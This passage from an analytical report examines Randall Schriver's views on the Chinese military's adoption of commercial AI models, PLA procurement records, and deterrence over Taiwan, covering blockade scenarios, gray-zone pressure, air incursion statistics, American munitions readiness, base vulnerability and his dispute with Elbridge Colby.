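Schriver and Kuiken took a delegation to China in July 2026, while the Commission was preparing this report. USCC said the purpose was to see the economic relationship firsthand and sharpen its work for Congress. The delegation visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). Hangzhou is relevant to AI because Alibaba and DeepSeek both have their headquarters there.

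The delegation did not get many of the meetings it wanted. Guancha reported, with some scorn, that Kuiken had complained of a cold reception. It also quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the Commission as a policy actor rather than a neutral fact-finder. Simon noted that the Commission had repeatedly urged closer scrutiny of Chinese technology policy, supply chains and AI. Letting the heads of leading companies speak candidly to it would therefore carry risks for Beijing and bring little benefit.

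Simon's explanation is convincing, because an executive who described a military contract to the commissioners could expect it to appear in their next report. But the lack of access makes the Commission rely more on Chinese documents, American intelligence and expert witnesses, few of whom have seen the PLA's systems in use.

### What the PLA is buying and using

Procurement records help fill the gap because military units have to describe the equipment they want. Two days after the Commission published its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a joint report on Chinese AI models. Smalley (2026) explained in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the joint report mainly concerns American companies that use these models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The joint report also has an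 annex on Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

The joint report also cites Chinese military procurement records, which ChinaTechNews described in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. It was interested in AI for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, practice networks where hackers train without touching real targets. It also planned to use AI to write medical records, help doctors make decisions, and develop software on isolated internal networks.

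Open-weight models suit such networks. Once a unit has downloaded one, it can run the model without an internet connection, and the developer cannot see how the unit uses the model or switch it off.

These records show that by 2026 Chinese military buyers were asking for commercial models by name, a change since the 2024 hearing. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said then that he could not point to any public PLA research on training generative AI models, although he would not have been surprised if experiments had begun. The work he had surveyed was mostly theoretical.

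Schriver distinguishes between developing a capability and seeing it in training. The cyber ranges come closest to meeting that second standard, since they exist for training. But records of what the PLA wanted for a range do not show how often its hackers use AI there or whether it makes them better. The servers for the command system are weaker evidence. Officers might use them to summarize reports, which would save time, or to recommend targets, which would matter far more in a war.

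The House committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The visits could have been for a joint project, a purchase or a security inspection.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, made a stronger claim. He told the Senate in April that the Chinese military was already using AI to increase its combat power (Washington Times, 2026). He thought AI appealed to the PLA as a way to find targets in large amounts of sensor data and to work out an opponent's intentions. His statement that the PLA uses AI deserves weight because he has access to intelligence that outside analysts lack. But his remarks about targets and intentions described why AI appeals to the PLA, and he named no system that it had put into service.

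Chinese officers have their own doubts about AI. Chinese models have improved enormously since the articles Bresnick studied were written, so some of the technical complaints in them may be out of date. Distrust may last longer because it also concerns who takes the blame. Stokes told the Commission in 2024 that mid-level commanders might be reluctant to use AI, which can fail in unexpected ways, when they would have to answer for both the military and the political results. A PLA commander also shares authority with a political commissar, which gives him another reason to be careful.

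With such caution, the PLA would lose some of the speed it wants from AI. If software identifies an American destroyer in ten seconds but an officer takes 20 minutes to check the result and get permission to fire, the ship can move more than 18 kilometers in the meantime. The PLA could avoid that delay by letting the software fire without an officer's approval, but it would risk hitting a merchant ship.

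## What does Schriver think China's advances mean for deterrence over Taiwan?

Schriver thinks deterrence over Taiwan is weakening, but he does not expect an invasion on any particular date. Deterrence here means persuading Chinese leaders that an attack would fail or would bring losses greater than the island is worth to them. In the July 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he spoke more about whether the United States could fight a war in the western Pacific, and whether Beijing believes it would, than about new Chinese weapons.

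### Winning without fighting

Schriver believes Beijing would prefer to make Taiwan's leaders give in without firing a shot. He thinks the purges, the PLA's lack of recent combat and Russia's experience in Ukraine have probably made Chinese leaders more cautious. He says the PLA's deadline to be ready is August 1, 2027, its hundredth anniversary, but he does not assume it will attack then.

American officials use 2027 in different ways. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. General Ronald Clark, who was Davidson's chief of staff and now commands the Army's Pacific forces, said in October 2026 that he still works toward 2027. According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), Clark meant a deadline for American preparations rather than a forecast of war.

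The annual threat assessment that American intelligence agencies published in March 2026 matches Schriver's view on the main points. Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported the agencies' finding that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027, had no fixed timetable, and preferred to avoid force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their finding that Chinese officials see a landing as "extremely challenging," with a high risk of failure. The assessment came out four months before Schriver's interview, so it does not independently confirm his view.

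ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) also has a short horizon, mainly covering threats during the following year. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) is more informative about the longer term. It reports American officials as saying that Beijing was waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election and might consider force if President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party won again. If they are right, the election matters more than the PLA's anniversary.

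A readiness date is dangerous even without a decision to attack. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Leaders can change their intentions in weeks, but the United States needs years to build missiles and bases, so it cannot wait for evidence that China has decided to attack.

"Winning without fighting" may also mean something more violent than Schriver has in mind. At USCC's *Hearing on China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024), J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies argued that most people misread the phrase, which comes from Sun Tzu. He said fighting takes two active sides, so destroying an enemy before he can form ranks also counts as winning without fighting. Read that way, the phrase could describe a surprise attack on American communications and sensors.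 The intelligence agencies' wording supports Schriver's interpretation of what Beijing wants now, but Dahm's would matter if Beijing gave up on winning politically.

### Blockade and the gray zone

Schriver told ChinaTalk that "a far more likely scenario is a blockade or a soft blockade" than an invasion. In a soft blockade, China might use coast guard inspections and legal threats to discourage shipping instead of having its navy close the ports. He also worried about gray-zone coercion, which stops short of armed conflict. China had just announced a persistent coast guard patrol east of Taiwan, which he saw as a way to claim the right to enforce the law there.

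The patrol has already radioed commercial ships with questions. Taiwan tells crews not to answer, but a captain worried about cargo and insurance will probably find it easier to reply. If a Chinese cutter rescues a fisherman, people will praise the rescue, and China will have acted as the police force in those waters. The patrol could later order inspections. Insurers might then raise their prices and shipping companies might stay away, without China firing a shot. Bryan Clark, one of the interviewers, pointed to Taiwan's need to keep importing liquefied natural gas and mentioned a figure of twelve days.

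American policy toward Taiwan covers blockades. *Ten More for Taiwan*, by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which treats attempts to decide Taiwan's future by "boycotts or embargoes" as a threat to peace in the western Pacific.

Schriver thought the Biden administration had focused too heavily on weapons for repelling an invasion. He understood why, since money was limited and an invasion was the most dangerous possibility. But he argued that failing to push back in the gray zone could unintentionally make an invasion more likely. He didn't explain this link in detail, but Beijing might take American inaction as a sign that Washington would not fight, and constant Chinese patrols would make it harder to notice real preparations for war.

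The opposite could also happen. The Taipei Times (2025) reported the Pentagon's view that Beijing could eventually see a full invasion as the only "prudent" way to take Taiwan. A blockade would give the United States and Japan time to respond, and Taiwan might hold out. Chinese leaders who expected coercion to fail might therefore invade instead of accepting the status quo. Resisting a blockade is still sensible, but it will deter an invasion only if Taiwan also has the weapons to defeat one.

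Schriver wants Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and the United States to link their sensors more closely. He also wants American forces to exercise with the Japanese and Filipinos to show that they could keep open a sea corridor from Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, to Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island. The trip is about 150 kilometers and would take a cargo ship five to six hours at 15 knots. Ships would enter or leave Japanese waters at Yonaguni, and radars and missiles placed there could protect them. The island itself is too small to supply Taiwan.

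The corridor would work best against a soft blockade. If American and Japanese ships escorted a tanker, the Chinese coast guard would have to let it through or risk a clash with two navies. In a full war, Chinese missiles could reach the whole route, and the five-hour trip would be far more dangerous. Practicing the escorts would test whether Tokyo would agree to take part, but Beijing would also learn the answer.

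Schriver thinks Taiwan would have to provide much of the deterrence itself. According to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. intervention hinges on Taiwan's own readiness*, he said after a tabletop exercise in Taipei that American forces might not arrive in time to help if the island fell too soon. He wanted Taiwan to prepare for a blockade and praised its government for putting resources into energy stability.

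### The rise in air incursions

In November 2025, Schriver cited Chinese incursions into Taiwan's air defense identification zone as evidence of growing gray-zone pressure. He said they had risen 15,000 percent in five years, from 20 in 2019 to 3,075 in 2024. The zone, where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves, extends well beyond Taiwan's territorial airspace, so entering it does not violate international law.

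The 2019 figure is a poor baseline because Taiwan's defense ministry began publishing daily reports only in September 2020. Counts of earlier flights rely on occasional announcements and press reports, which probably missed some, and Schriver didn't explain where his 20 came from. With such a small base, a few missed flights change the percentage a lot. If the true number was 60, the increase was about 5,000 percent.

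The increase is smaller if we compare only years with daily reports. Taiwan reported roughly 970 incursions in 2021, the first full year of such reports, so the 2024 total was a little more than three times as high. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Commission counted 3,056 incursions in 2025 by October 10, up 33 percent from 2,301 in the same part of 2024. These numbers are much more comparable, and they still show a serious increase.

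More flights give Chinese crews practice and wear out the Taiwanese pilots who have to respond. They also make it harder to tell a routine day from the first hours of an attack. But China could send aircraft near Taiwan every day without having enough ships to land an army there, so the number of flights is a better measure of pressure than of readiness to invade.

### American readiness

Schriver's strongest doubts are about munitions and contested logistics, the work of moving fuel, weapons and spare parts while an enemy attacks the ships and bases that handle them. He told ChinaTalk that both had worried him before the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and that the United States was surely no better off now. He said the Pentagon's assurances did not convince him.

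The Commission had asked for a way to check those assurances. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) urged Congress to make the Pentagon assess its compliance with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires it to maintain the capacity "to resist any resort to force or other forms of coercion" against Taiwan. The Pentagon would have to judge whether it could respond to a Taiwan crisis and to gray-zone coercion, and whether it could still comply while also dealing with aggression by Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would have to identify present and future gaps in classified and public reports.

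Schriver summed this up as "show your homework, do the math." Suppose American forces need 1,000 anti-ship missiles for the first two weeks of a war and own 1,200. If another conflict has tied up 300 and no ship is free to carry another 300 of them from California, they can fire only 600. A useful assessment would have to count the missiles that can reach the fight as well as the total in storage. But the Pentagon would be assessing itself, and would probably keep the most revealing numbers secret.

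The third assessment is about what Schriver calls "opportunistic aggression," in which Beijing moves against Taiwan while American forces are busy with another war. He had no public figures for how much the fighting in Ukraine and Iran had reduced American capacity, and new production might have replaced some of the losses. His doubt is reasonable, but without the assessment nobody outside the government can say how large the gap is.

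After meeting Xi, President Trump called arms sales to Taiwan a bargaining chip. Schriver said this put the United States "firmly out of compliance" with the Taiwan Relations Act. The act's text partly supports him, because it requires the president and Congress to decide what to sell based solely on their judgment of Taiwan's needs. But it leaves that judgment to them, and Trump's remark did not itself refuse a sale. According to Defense News, the administration had announced a record $11 billion package in December 2025.

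### Bases within range

Schriver was already worried about readiness when he co-chaired the Commission's March 21, 2024 hearing on what American analysts often call China's "anti-access/area denial" strategy. He preferred the term "counter-intervention," because China's aim is to keep American forces out of a regional war. In his opening remarks, he said that between a quarter and a third of American forces in the western Pacific were in Okinawa alone, where Chinese missiles could easily reach them.

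Washington was trying to spread its forces by gaining access to more sites in the Philippines, Australia and Japan's southwestern islands. Schriver feared that some of the access agreements existed only on paper, and that the PLA could adapt before anyone built the runways and warehouses.

Thomas Shugart, of the Center for a New American Security, explained why concentration was dangerous. In 2017, he and a colleague had estimated that a surprise missile attack could crater every runway at every major American air base in Japan and destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground. China's missile stocks had since grown severalfold. Shugart advised commissioners that if China began a war with such an attack, they should not count on ships in port or aircraft parked in the open after the first 30 minutes.

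Schriver asked whether China's kill chain had weak points that the United States could attack. Dahm replied that the PLA expects to lose some satellites and communications, so it buys enough overlapping systems to keep information moving. Near China's coast, it can also back up satellites with equipment on land. Destroying one part of the chain might therefore achieve little, and American forces would have to disrupt several parts at once.

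He then asked whether the PLA trains realistically enough to manage such complicated systems under attack. Cristina Garafola of RAND said it now trains in harsh weather and practices repairs in the field. But units may prepare their equipment specially for an exercise, so a success there does not show how they would cope in a long war.

Shugart thought the PLA's doubts about itself were justified and made an accidental war less likely. He worried more about an invasion that Chinese leaders had planned in detail for a chosen day, because officers following a detailed plan need to improvise less. Schriver can therefore take only limited comfort from China's lack of combat experience. Inexperience would hurt the PLA most if Taiwan and the United States could disrupt the plan early.

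Schriver also asked whether Beijing saw slow American construction as a weakness. Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise, of the Center for Naval Analyses, said Chinese writers had noticed the delays. But they had been shocked by how quickly the United States and NATO helped Ukraine, and believed American forces had become better at tracking Chinese submarines and closing off the straits into the Pacific. The writings she had read suggest that Chinese experts are more impressed by American capabilities than Schriver is.

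### What Beijing fears

Schriver considers military strength important, but he told ChinaTalk that what the Chinese really fear is "the alliance piece." He wants Beijing to believe that attacking Taiwan could draw in a coalition and lead to European sanctions, possible pressure from India and a threat to close the Strait of Malacca, through which much of China's imported oil passes. He therefore thought it counterproductive to tell Europeans to stay out of Asia.

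Schriver was encouraged by Japan, which he said had doubled its defense budget in three years instead of the planned five. But its new missiles still depend on American sensors, so Japan could not fully use them against moving ships if the United States hesitated. Japan's rearmament therefore strengthens the alliance but does not enable Japan to defend Taiwan on its own.

China's behavior toward Japan supports Schriver's view that Beijing takes coalitions seriously. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response, China put pressure on Tokyo. According to Defense News, American intelligence agencies thought the pressure was meant partly to deter other countries from making similar statements. Schriver was astonished that the Trump administration had rebuked Takaichi, since American officials had for decades wanted Japan to say something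 like that.

The Malacca threat is less convincing. Shugart told the USCC hearing that China has more than 8,000 merchant ships, and that other countries' ships also carry its trade. He gave the example of the *Ever Given*, a Japanese-owned container ship chartered by a Taiwanese company and with Indian officers. Stopping such ships would hurt friendly countries too. Shugart had also seen no public evidence that the United States and its allies practiced stopping merchant ships.

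### The dispute with Elbridge Colby

Schriver disagrees with Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, about how much visible political support adds to deterrence. Schriver objected that President Lai had not made a transit stop in the United States and that Washington had moved annual defense talks with Taiwan to Alaska and lowered their level. He thinks Beijing concludes from such decisions that Americans are not willing to fight. He said Colby would answer that "nothing else matters other than whether you are militarily capable."

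Colby's own statements are less absolute. In July 2022, shortly before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, he said China was close to being able to attack and the United States had to strengthen its defenses quickly. "Symbolism is not necessary at this stage," he added, as The Marathon Initiative's *Elbridge Colby Quoted In Nikkei Asia* (2022) records. He was arguing about priorities at a dangerous time. In an undated statement on the website of the consultancy WestExec, he also wanted to strengthen deterrence by ending any ambiguity about how the United States would react to an attack, which would itself be a political signal.

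Schriver and Colby agree more than Schriver's description suggests. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Colby said at his confirmation hearing that Taiwan's fall would be a disaster for American interests, and that he pressed Taiwan to spend much more on defense. Schriver also ties American intervention to Taiwan's own preparations. Colby's strategy depends on a coalition against China, although a commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that the strategy neglected deterrent measures outside military operations and alliances.

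Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that deterrence is strongest when China believes that the United States and others could inflict severe harm in response and probably would. Suppose American intervention would do China 100 units of harm and Chinese leaders put its likelihood at 20 percent. The expected harm is 20 units. Doubling either the harm or the likelihood raises it to 40, but if either is close to zero, doubling the other adds almost nothing. Leaders don't calculate this neatly, but the example shows why deterrence depends on more than capability.

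Not every gesture necessarily helps. Washington gives up little by allowing a transit stop, so Beijing may learn little from one. Canceling a stop under Chinese pressure reveals more, because it shows that the pressure worked. Schriver made a similar point about Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. He thought the trip itself had done less harm than the Biden administration's public opposition to it, which led Beijing to believe it could stop her.

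An exchange at the 2024 hearing supports Colby's order of priorities. Shugart said the worst position would be to convince China that the United States was certain to fight, without protecting American forces from a first strike. Chinese commanders would then have a strong reason to attack Okinawa at the start. Schriver raised the same danger when he warned about the crowded bases there. The most useful signals would therefore be ones that also make American forces harder to destroy, such as finished runways in the Philippines or a rehearsed convoy to Yonaguni.
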